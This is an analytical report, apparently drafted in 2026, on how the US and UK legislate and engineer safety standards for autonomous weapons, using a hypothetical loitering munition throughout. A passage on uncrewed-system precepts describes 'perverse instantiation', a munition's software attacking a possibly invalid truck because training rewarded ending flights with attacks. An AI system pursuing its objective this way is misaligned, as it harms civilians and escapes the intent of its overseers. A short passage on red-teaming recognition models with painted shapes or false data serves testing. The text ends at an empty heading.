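The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee reported S. 4784, its draft of the annual defence law, on June 15 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Section 1647 keeps the Coons-Reed structure and repeats the clause on standards word for word. It still does not specify members, a chair, a deadline or a budget for the group.

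| Subject | The directive | Coons-Reed bill | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Weapons | Weapons and AI capabilities of any kind | Lethal autonomous weapons, and AI that supports lethal targeting |
| First decision | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three officials, who must agree | The research under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding | The research under secretary or someone the secretary designates, who consults the vice chairman both times |
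| Length of approval | No fixed limit | Three years | Three years |
| Weapon that nobody monitors | Possible after senior review | Possible if no defence committee objects | No matching exception |
| Testing duties | Apply on every purchasing route | All twelve apply to every covered system | All twelve apply at Level 2, but only the relevant ones at Level 1 |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review | Research under secretary can waive the updated legal review | No waiver, but a clause protects rapid deployment in a crisis or war |

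The narrower section no longer covers payroll software. But the committee kept the exception for systems that are not weapons, which is hard to reconcile with its new rule that the section applies to AI used in lethal targeting.

The committee softened the policy statement from "continuous and rigorous" human oversight to "appropriate" oversight, but added several requirements. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and crews would take regular tests in identifying targets without the machine. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

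Some of the new design features, including an operator's ability to supervise a weapon and stop it, apply only when "appropriate given system design". The Army could argue that supervision is never appropriate for a munition with no data link. But the committee kept the unconditional duty to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons and removed the exception for weapons that nobody monitors. The department's lawyers would have to decide which rule governed such a munition.

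A change to the definition of an autonomous weapon could matter even more. Under section 1647, a weapon is not autonomous "solely because" it uses terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of its flight, to track a "target class" that an operator designated at or before launch. The directive, by contrast, treats a whole class of vehicle as too broad a selection for a semi-autonomous weapon. The Army could claim that its crew designates a target class by loading a list of vehicle types. On a stricter reading of section 1647, an hour of searching is not terminal guidance.

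The committee's list of exceptions is also narrower. It exempts terminal guidance only if the operator designated an individual target and the weapon does not have to distinguish among several. If the looser wording were adopted, many of the weapons that most need review could be exempt.

The most useful addition is a central repository of incidents. The department would have to collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but did not attack it. The repository would follow aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which is separate from the agency that could penalise them. Section 1647 does not name an operator for the military version, so a similar separation is not guaranteed. It also does not require the working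 group to use the reports, although a record of how weapons fail would be some of the best evidence for a standard.

The committee removed the waiver for legal reviews, but wrote that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a crisis or war. A service might assert that those conditions applied, without asking any official for a waiver. The committee described the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but set no end date. The secretary would report to Congress on it every year until January 2037.

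Section 1653 of the same draft requires regulations that keep weapons consistent with the directive or its successor, so the committee evidently expected a directive to remain in force alongside the new law. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the draft would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. That command could well buy or modify autonomous weapons, but section 1647 does not list it among the organisations that may ask the working group for advice.

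### Rival bills and the negotiated text

Senators Mark Kelly, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff also proposed bills on military AI in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require the secretary to designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and support for lethal targeting. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve each application in writing before operational deployment.

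Gillibrand's bill makes realistic testing a condition of that approval, which closes a gap in the Coons-Reed checklist. It also requires the secretary to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The committees cannot veto a deployment under the notice rule, so it avoids the constitutional problem.

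The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would instead order the department to update its own policies, including the directive. The new policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing and human involvement according to risk, and allow rapid revalidation, which might help with models that developers retrain often. The draft's summary mentions no new working group, but another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. The two chambers therefore seemed closer to agreeing on collecting incident reports than on who should write standards.

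The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in the defence law to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons have less reason to welcome section 1647, because the section would make it official policy to use autonomy as much as practicable.

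The administration has given mixed signals. The president's June memorandum calls for reliable AI, but the department could regard a statutory review as one of the "unnecessary barriers" it was told to remove. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustrations between them.

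The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on December 8. Negotiators had drawn on the Senate committee's draft and on the bill that the House passed in July. It is unclear whether section 1647 or its working group survived. The House text contains a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, a much narrower subject than Coons and Reed proposed for the group. If the proposed group did not survive, the existing one continues under the directive, at the department's discretion.

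## How a safety standard for weapon autonomy is written

Whoever issues safety standards for autonomous weapons will probably start from Military Standard 882E, the method American engineers already use to find and grade a weapon's hazards. The Department of Defense published the original text of this edition as *System Safety* (2012). The Air Force, which maintains the standard, issued the first changes in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), and that version still appears to be current. An Air Force safety supplement from May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, cites 882E and not a successor.

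The standard gives engineers a procedure for working out how serious each hazard is, how closely they must check the software involved, and what level of risk an official is being asked to accept. It sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target.

### From a hazard to a risk level

Engineers begin by listing hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. For the Army's loitering munition, one hazard would be that the recognition model misclassifies a civilian truck as a military one while the munition is searching for a target. This could happen even if the motor, fuze and warhead all worked as designed. Engineers record each hazard in a log that both the company and the government can read, along with its causes, the countermeasures, the evidence that they work, and the name of whoever accepts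 the remaining risk.

The engineers then grade how bad the result could be. A catastrophic result is a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one is a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal results include an injury that makes someone miss a day of work and losses of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. An attack on a civilian truck is catastrophic because it would probably kill the driver. An attack on a full bus gets the same grade because the scale has no higher grade for multiple deaths.

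Next comes likelihood. The standard describes six levels in words, and an appendix suggests figures for them.

| Level | Meaning over the life of one item | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | At least 1 in 10 |
| Probable | Will happen several times | From 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | From 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
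| Remote | Unlikely but possible | From 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen | Below 1 in a million |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen, because the hazard is gone | None |

A second table combines the two grades into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is a High risk if frequent, probable or occasional, a Serious risk if remote, and a Medium risk if improbable. A hazard that could kill someone is therefore at least a Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it.

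Engineers have to choose a unit to count, such as flight hours, firings or years of service. A loitering munition flies once, so one flight is the natural unit. Suppose trials show that the model mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, and that the camera passes over 20 civilian trucks in a typical flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per flight is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, which counts as "probable" and makes the risk High.

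Over empty desert, where the munition might encounter one civilian truck every two flights, the chance drops to about 1 in 2,000, which makes the hazard "remote" and the risk Serious. Along a highway with 200 trucks, the chance is about 18%, which is "frequent". The software is identical in all three places, so a risk level for this munition means little without a description of the traffic.

The developers would need an error rate below about 1 in 20,000 to bring the 20-truck flight down from High to Serious, and about 1 in 20 million to reach Medium. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A model that mistakes one make of fuel tanker for a military truck will tend to do so with every tanker of that make, so its average error rate could be low even if a mistake is nearly certain outside a particular depot.

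### Reducing the risk and accepting the rest

Engineers are supposed to try countermeasures in a fixed order, starting with the most effective. The first is to eliminate the hazard through design, which the Army could mostly do by leaving supply trucks off the target list. Failing that, engineers change the design to reduce the risk, perhaps by shrinking the largest search area a crew can enter. Third, they add safety devices, such as a second sensor that has to agree with the camera. Warning devices come fourth, and would do little here because the munition has no data link to send a warning.

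Procedures and training rank last among the ways to reduce a hazard's risk. The standard advises against relying on them alone when a hazard could kill, so a manual instruction to keep away from highways would be a poor safeguard. Training also cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" row.

An official must then accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the department's acquisition instructions, the programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, the executive above the manager can accept Serious ones, and only the head of acquisition for the service can accept High ones. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree to any Serious or High risk. For an Army munition, all of these people would normally work for the Army. That is reasonable when the risk falls on soldiers, whose commanders have a say. Civilian truck drivers have no representative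 in the process, which is one reason for senior officials outside the service to review an autonomous weapon as well.

The 2023 changes made the standard more explicit about civilians. Under the original text, engineers already had to consider effects on "the public". Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explained that the revision added a definition of civilian harm and listed measures to reduce it among the requirements engineers should identify. The department's plan for protecting civilians had also called for safety reviews to consider specific features, including a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. Hales's list of the changes doesn't mention either feature.

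### Grading software by how much it controls

882E warns engineers that they cannot estimate the reliability of software as they would for hardware. A factory can test thousands of identical bolts to estimate how often one will snap, but software is usually specific to one weapon and doesn't wear out. Engineers instead combine the severity of the hazard with the amount of control the software has to get a "criticality index" from 1 to 5, with 1 the strictest.

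| Software category | What the software does | Index if the hazard could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
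| Influential | Gives an operator information, but the operator needn't act on it to prevent an accident | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no control over anything dangerous and supplies no safety information | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigour", or how much checking the software needs. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip analysing the code, and at index 3 the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further. If a programme leaves out the work for index 1, its manager must either fund that work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk.

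"Autonomous" means something different in 882E than in the directive, where it depends on who selects the target. A gun that picks its own targets while sailors stand ready to stop it is autonomous under the directive, but its software might be only semi-autonomous under 882E. Anyone writing a standard for autonomous weapons will have to choose one meaning or use different words.

The munition's recognition model falls into the autonomous category because nobody can intervene after launch. Giving the crew a data link and a stop button would move it to the second category, but the index would stay at 1. This seems right, because a crew may not press the button in time. If an operator had to approve each attack and the munition also had several independent safeguards, the index would fall to 2 and the engineers could skip analysing the code. The lower index relies on the operator to catch the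 software's mistakes. A tired crew that approves whatever appears on the screen would be a weak safeguard, but the category would not change.

### Why a learned classifier defeats the method

The rigour tasks work because engineers can read conventional software and may find, for example, the line that would let a warhead arm too early. A recognition model distinguishes trucks using learned numbers instead of written rules, so the Army's engineers could complete all the analysis required at index 1 and learn almost nothing about how often the munition would attack a civilian truck.

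The remaining option is testing, which can only give a success rate for conditions like those in the trial. In its slides, NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command, accordingly advised that expectations for an AI system should define a likelihood of success. Engineers therefore still need a probability, which the software method was meant to let them do without, and demonstrating a very low probability of failure takes a great many trials.

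In January 2021 the Air Force drafted a successor, 882F, with a cover letter that described the existing guidance as "woefully lacking" on machine learning. Christopher Green, a Navy engineer giving his own views, quoted the letter in a conference talk (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The letter attributed the shortcoming to the old assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The problem is more that nobody can tell from the design which pictures a recognition model will get wrong. Most of these models are deterministic once training stops, so a model that gets a particular picture wrong will normally get it wrong every time.

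The draft was to have a separate criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished. Green also described fourteen rigour tasks that Bruce Nagy, a Navy safety specialist, had devised for AI. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The number a programme must complete depends on the level of confidence required. For each task, developers answer questions about the model's safety and reliability.

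Such questions would help most with the training data, where many of the faults start. Green's list of causes includes mislabelled pictures, missing rare cases and a model trained towards the wrong goal. An engineer can look for all of these before the first flight. For the munition, the engineer might check whether the training pictures include civilian trucks painted green, or military trucks on city streets. The answers could show that an impressive test score was worthless, though they would not give the Army an error rate.

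### Six years of revising one standard

In September 2021 the department chartered the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group to decide what to do about 882E. This working group is separate from the group that supports the senior review. The military services and the Missile Defense Agency have seats on it.

Federal policy favours private standards where they are practical, so the group first looked for one that could replace 882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates and ten features that a replacement would need. Only one candidate, from the engineering society SAE International, looked viable. The group rejected that standard in December 2022 because it had no mandatory table for grading risk, didn't require anyone's approval before people were exposed to a hazard, and used wording that wasn't binding in a contract.

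The group then searched 882E for faults and had found 62 gaps by October 2024. Officials planned to publish 882F in stages, then start on 882G, if the department's standardisation council agreed to keep the standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). 882F does not appear to have been published, almost six years after the first draft.

Training has moved faster than the standard. In *Workforce Development* (2024), Chris DeLuca and Wil Vega, who run the Pentagon's system-safety work, described new courses that cover a criticality index and rigour tasks for AI. Engineers are therefore learning a method that the published standard, 882E, doesn't require. A programme manager who is short of money could refuse to pay for it and still comply.

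### Safety precepts for uncrewed systems

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) deals with autonomy more directly. It sets out 36 short principles for drones and other uncrewed systems: nine on managing a programme, twelve on operating the systems and fifteen on designing them. Experts from the armed services updated the guide from a 2007 edition. According to the Department's January 2022 announcement, it was partly meant to support the services' safety reviews.

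The guide covers dangers that 882E doesn't name, including "perverse instantiation", in which a system does unintended harm to complete its mission. If developers had rewarded the munition's software in training for ending every flight with an attack, it might attack a truck that may not be a valid target in the last minutes of an hour-long flight. The guide also discusses fixed checkpoints and ways to limit autonomous functions. On the munition, a checkpoint might be a few lines of ordinary code that keep the warhead from arming outside the search area or after the time limit.

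Engineers can read those lines and test them almost completely, so checkpoints are probably the most dependable protection for a weapon with a learned model. They limit where and when the model's mistakes can do damage. But they can't correct a mistake, because a civilian truck inside the search area satisfies all of these rules.

The precepts are advisory, but a programme that departs from one should record its engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting risk should approve any danger that results. This flexibility suits a field in which designs vary so much, although a busy official may too easily approve a weak but well-written justification. The guide uses "control entity" for either a person or software with authority to control the system, and "operator" for a control entity that is a person. Software alone could therefore meet a requirement that a control entity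 supervise the munition.

### The weapon safety boards

Specialist boards in the armed services check whether programmes have done this work. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page lists the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board. The Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which it set up after disastrous fires on aircraft carriers in the 1960s. A programme gives its board a "safety data package" containing the hazard analyses and risk assessments that engineers produce under 882E. The *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* explains how to prepare the package.

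If several services want the same weapon, their boards could make conflicting demands. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.69* (2014), a manual on joint reviews, therefore requires the services' boards for weapons, fuzes, ignition systems and software to work together and produce one set of findings. An Air Force memorandum has since given programmes a way to get a munitions board review for an urgent need, which is better than skipping the review to save time.

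These boards have an advantage over a new standards group because they already review many weapons and know which faults recur. But they have traditionally worried about weapons that explode among their own side. A munition that flies as designed and destroys the wrong truck is a different kind of accident, and it isn't clear how closely the boards examine target recognition. The 2023 wording on civilian harm at least gives them grounds to ask about it.

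### Turning questions into requirements

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by starting with people's worries about autonomous weapons. CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the Navy, collected hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of these weapons. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, extracted 565 "risk elements" from them and sorted these under 13 headings. The headings cover common terminology, legal accountability, the degree of autonomy and the need for it, command and control, protected people and objects, records kept before and during operations, teamwork between people and machines, testing, training, the length and area of a mission, and civil rights.

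The elements are written as questions so that buyers can turn them into "shall" statements in contracts and commanders can use them as a checklist before an operation. Stumborg and colleagues wanted the department to keep an official version of the list and publish as much of it as possible. They also wanted ethical safeguards to become a "key performance parameter", a requirement that can endanger a whole programme if it is not met.

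Some of the headings go beyond 882E. Under "necessity of autonomy", for example, a buyer has to consider whether autonomy brings a military advantage that justifies the added risk. An engineer using 882E normally takes the weapon's mission as given. If the Army found that it could destroy most supply trucks with a munition that an operator steers, it would have little reason to accept the added danger to civilian drivers.

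Converting these questions into contract language is difficult because each requirement must be specific enough to test. For example, no tester could fairly pass or fail a weapon on the requirement that "the munition shall recognise protected vehicles". The Army would still have to specify how often it must recognise vehicles that the law protects, at what distance, in what light and with how much dust on the red cross. Stumborg and colleagues hoped to turn ethical principles into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". A buyer can use their list to decide what to measure, but somebody else has to choose the numbers.

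A more recent proposal would organise the work by function. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argued that autonomous weapons aren't a meaningful class, because designers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Few people object to software that plans a robot's path, but recognising a person's face in order to attack is deeply controversial. Software that only advises a human can also contribute to civilian deaths, although it falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

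One proposal would create two databases. A public, international one would describe each function, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developer of a particular weapon would keep a second, mostly confidential one. Its eleven categories would add the weapon's internal parts and outside connections, and the risks to watch for during design, purchase, testing, training and deployment. For facial recognition, for example, the developer would have to consider whether the system can detect that its target is wounded or surrendering, and how it handles disguises.

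The second database resembles the hazard log under 882E, but with more attention to how functions interact and who was responsible at each stage. For the munition, it might show that the recognition team had tested pictures taken from 200 metres while the navigation team had set the search height at 600 metres. Conn and colleagues acknowledged that the categories are a starting point. The proposal has no pass mark and gives nobody the power to reject a weapon, so it would work better as a source for a standard than as a replacement for one.

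Part of their scheme comes from a 2024 framework by the standards arm of IEEE, an engineering association. The framework maps the main points at which people make decisions during a military system's life. NATO's AOP-52, which is older and more technical, gives guidance on the safety of computing systems in munitions, and 882E refers engineers to it for help with software analyses. AOP-52 was already in use in 2012, so it can't have been written for most of the machine-learning software now going into weapons. The certification standard that NATO's AI review board is working on might eventually cover that software.

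### Prescribed measures and argued cases

A standard can tell engineers exactly what to build. The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent accidental arming by itself. Different physical conditions must release them, such as the jolt of launch and the rush of air in flight. An inspector can quickly check whether a design complies. The rule works because engineers understand how fuzes fail, and fuzes fail in much the same ways in most weapons.

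By comparison, 882E prescribes a procedure and lets engineers choose the measures. The SAE paper *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define the measures for each level of risk, and suggests borrowing from the car industry's safety standard. Devoid and Middendorf argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that machine learning needs its own safety process. Either approach would make 882E more specific, but nobody yet knows of a measure for learned models as simple and reliable as two locks on a fuze.

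In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056 requires the developer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the loitering munition, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to use against supply trucks in open desert. The developer would support this with smaller claims: that the training images represent the trucks in that desert, that trials measured the error rate properly, that crews can't set a search area that contains a highway, and that someone will notice if the traffic changes. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims, and the main claim fails if one it depends on fails.

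This kind of argument suits learned software because the developer can explain why a set of trials and limits should be enough without having to point to a line of code. The developer must also state where the argument stops applying. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for making such arguments. It has six stages, which run from defining the model's safety role through data, training and verification to deployment, and developers write part of the argument at each stage.

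A safety case also depends heavily on an honest author and a sceptical reader. A prescriptive rule is cruder, but harder to satisfy with persuasive writing alone. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A proper reading of the safety case would probably have exposed the danger.

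The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rule book, and the first part of this one is a directive that ministry staff and the armed forces must follow. It covers every kind of AI, from office software to weapons, throughout its life. Its main purpose is to turn the ethical principles the ministry announced in 2022 into duties for particular people. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and the main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

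JSP 936 applies alongside the ministry's safety rules, so a team with a loitering munition would have to assess its ethical risks and also make a safety case. JSP 936 doesn't set a general limit on how often a recognition model may err. British officials therefore face much the same problem as American ones, though they at least receive an argument for the error rate the developer has chosen.

### How a document binds a contractor

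A defence department usually makes a standard binding on a company by citing it in a contract, since publishing it is not enough. If an American contract cites 882E and nothing more, the company has to follow only the definitions and the general requirements, which include the severity, probability and software tables. The contract must call individually for each optional task, such as an analysis of which software functions could contribute to an accident, so two companies can both comply with 882E after doing very different amounts of work. The appendices are only guidance, so the probabilities in the table above don't bind anyone unless the contract makes them binding.

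A contract also fixes which edition of the standard applies. If the Air Force published 882F next year with good rules for AI, a company that had signed under 882E could keep following the old edition until the parties amended the contract, and it would probably want more money for the change. The general requirements also cover subcontractors, because the main contractor has to pass the relevant safety requirements down to them. This matters for the munition, whose recognition model might come from a small software firm that has never dealt with the Army.

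Departments can also issue instructions, which bind their own officials. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, point to an engineering instruction that requires a programme's lead engineer to apply the 882E method. The instruction affects the company building the weapon only if officials write the requirement into the contract or refuse to accept the weapon without the required evidence. JSP 936 works in the same way for British suppliers.

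Congress can order a department to write a standard. The House text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, for example, has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. If it becomes law, Pentagon officials will first have to write the standard, tell programme offices to use it and cite it in new contracts. Companies that make such weapons won't have to change anything immediately. A standard for networked weapons may mostly cover how they exchange data, with little on how they avoid shooting at a passing helicopter.

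Congress could shorten this route by forbidding the department to buy or field a weapon that doesn't meet the standard. Officials would then have to enforce it, and companies would have a strong reason to comply before anyone asked them to. Doing this too early would be risky, because if the standard contained a bad number, neither the programme manager nor the defence secretary could correct it for a particular weapon unless Congress had given them a way to.

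Whichever route officials use, they need a requirement that a company can fail. For the munition, the Army might require that the model mistake no more than one civilian truck in 20,000 for a military one, in daylight over open desert, when tested on trucks and roads that the developer has never used for training. It would also specify who runs the trial, which official may accept a worse result, and which software changes require the company to repeat the trial. A company might consider the limit unreasonable and a campaigner might consider it too generous, but both would know what error rate the Army had agreed to accept.

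## How much testing a standard can demand

Testers have to judge whether the munition's recognition model meets a limit of one mistake in 20,000 civilian trucks by running trials and counting the mistakes. A poor model can get through a hundred trials without a mistake by luck, so the standard also has to specify how many trials are enough.

### What a clean record proves

Call the chance of failure in a single trial p. The chance of success is then 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually choose n so that a weapon whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

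n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need over 50% more trials.

| Failure limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
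|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 59,900 | about 94,900 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

These figures are for 95% confidence. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), this means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the weapon is safe enough. The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. A limit of 1 in 100 requires 459 trials without a failure at 99% confidence but only 69 at 50%, so a standard that states an error rate without a confidence level lets the company decide how much testing to do.

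Companies can also exploit a clean-record rule by repeating the test until a model passes. A model that fails once in 100 trials on average has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the company submits ten slightly different versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The standard should therefore require companies to report every attempt and to run more trials after a failed attempt.

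The rule can also lead the Army to reject good weapons. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 100, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. With 473 trials and one permitted failure, the chance of wrongly rejecting it falls to about 8%, though the extra trials cost money.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. A few million miles could be enough for injuries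 and crashes, which are more common.

The Army's limit is easier to test than that. If a typical flight passes 20 civilian trucks, 59,900 encounters would take about 3,000 flights. The munition destroys itself when it attacks, so testers would put its camera and model on a reusable drone. At ten flights a day, they would finish in about 300 days. This is expensive but possible, whereas testing a limit of one truck in a million would take about 41 years at the same pace.

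### Why trials count for less than they seem to

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but a recognition model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose testers show a model 30 kinds of civilian truck, 100 times each, and it makes no errors. If the 3,000 encounters were independent, they would be enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the model's mistakes depend mainly on the kind of truck, the testers have effectively tested only 30 cases. Thirty successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the model misidentifies fewer than about one in ten kinds of truck.

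Trials must also resemble real use. The model might misidentify one civilian truck in 10,000 in clear air but one in 50 in blowing dust. If a fifth of its wartime encounters happen in dust, its overall error rate is about 1 in 245. If testers fly only in clear air, the model has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a mistake, in which case the Army would wrongly conclude that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000.

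An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If supply units learn that a certain net hides their trucks from the model, they will hang it on every truck, and a condition that was rare in the trials becomes normal. The main effect is that the munition misses. The danger to civilians grows when the enemy disguises military trucks as civilian ones, because the Army may respond by retraining the model to attack trucks that look civilian. An error rate measured last year may therefore be a poor guide to the next battle, even if the software hasn't changed.

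Zhao and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with cars. The simple calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but a major software update or a move to another country can change the rate. Strigini (2025), who co-wrote that paper, conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the assumption is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. A claim that isn't justified even for an unchanging system in unchanging surroundings can't be justified when either changes. An advisory group can use the formula the same way. A company that reports 200 clean trials has shown, at best, that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 67, however realistic the trials were.

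### Choosing trials to find faults

Testers can't cover every situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that could affect an autonomous system, including rain, sun angle, vegetation, snow, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly forces and enemy action. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. This is plausible, since 15 factors with four settings each produce about a billion combinations, and 20 produce about a trillion.

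One remedy is to choose trials by scenario coverage. In combinatorial testing, engineers select trials that together include every pair of settings, or every group of three. A few dozen well-chosen flights can cover all the pairs among 15 factors. If the model fails whenever low sun coincides with wet roads, one of those flights should expose it. If the engineers cover only pairs, they will probably miss a fault that requires low sun, wet roads and a green tarpaulin together.

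Coverage trials are good at finding faults but poor at measuring an error rate, because they include rare conditions more often than the weapon would meet them in use. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result if they know how common its condition is. They can check records for weather but have to guess at enemy behaviour. It would be sensible to choose some flights to cover the conditions and find faults, and to draw others at random from realistic missions to measure the error rate.

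Red-teaming goes further because testers play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. They might paint shapes on a civilian truck until the model classifies it as military, or feed false data into the system. Within a week, such a team can find a weakness that random trials would never reveal. But if it finds nothing, the Army learns only that this team failed with the time and tools it had. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats.

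### Simulation and earlier evidence

A simulator can show the recognition model a million trucks overnight, including in situations that would be dangerous to stage. Car companies already rely heavily on simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads without a human in control and simulated more than 10 billion, or about 500 simulated miles for every real one.

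A million simulated encounters give a precise error rate in the simulator. Whether that rate holds over a real desert depends on details such as how the simulator renders dust, shadows and heat haze. Live flights can check this for common events but not for rare ones. If the simulated rate is one mistake in 20,000 trucks and the real rate is the same, 300 live encounters have a 98.5% chance of containing no mistakes. If the real rate is four times as high, the chance is still about 94%, so 300 encounters without a mistake would hardly distinguish the two rates.

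Testers can learn more from a few live flights by comparing them with simulated ones on measurements that every flight produces, such as the distance at which the model first recognises a truck and the confidence it assigns. If these differ between the simulator and the desert, the simulator's predictions about rare mistakes deserve little trust. A match makes those predictions more believable but doesn't prove them.

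The Department of Defense's guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing. It recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals, and suggests running the weapon's actual software in them where practical. That requires access to the software. The Army would be wise to secure this access in the original contract, because a company that has already won the order has less reason to grant it.

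Evidence from before the trials can also reduce the number of test encounters needed. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to use it. Engineers state a limited belief about the system, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. Suppose the Army's engineers are 90% confident, before any flights, that the model misidentifies at most one truck in 100,000. They would then need about 18,700 encounters without an error to be 95% confident that it meets the limit of 1 in 20,000. If they started only 80% confident, they would need about 39,000.

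Here "95% confident" does mean a 95% probability, but that probability depends on the starting belief, which is hard to justify for a recognition model. For a car, Zhao and colleagues pointed to simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The munition's fixed limits on time and area could justify similar confidence, but only that it won't attack outside those limits.

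### What American testers have to do

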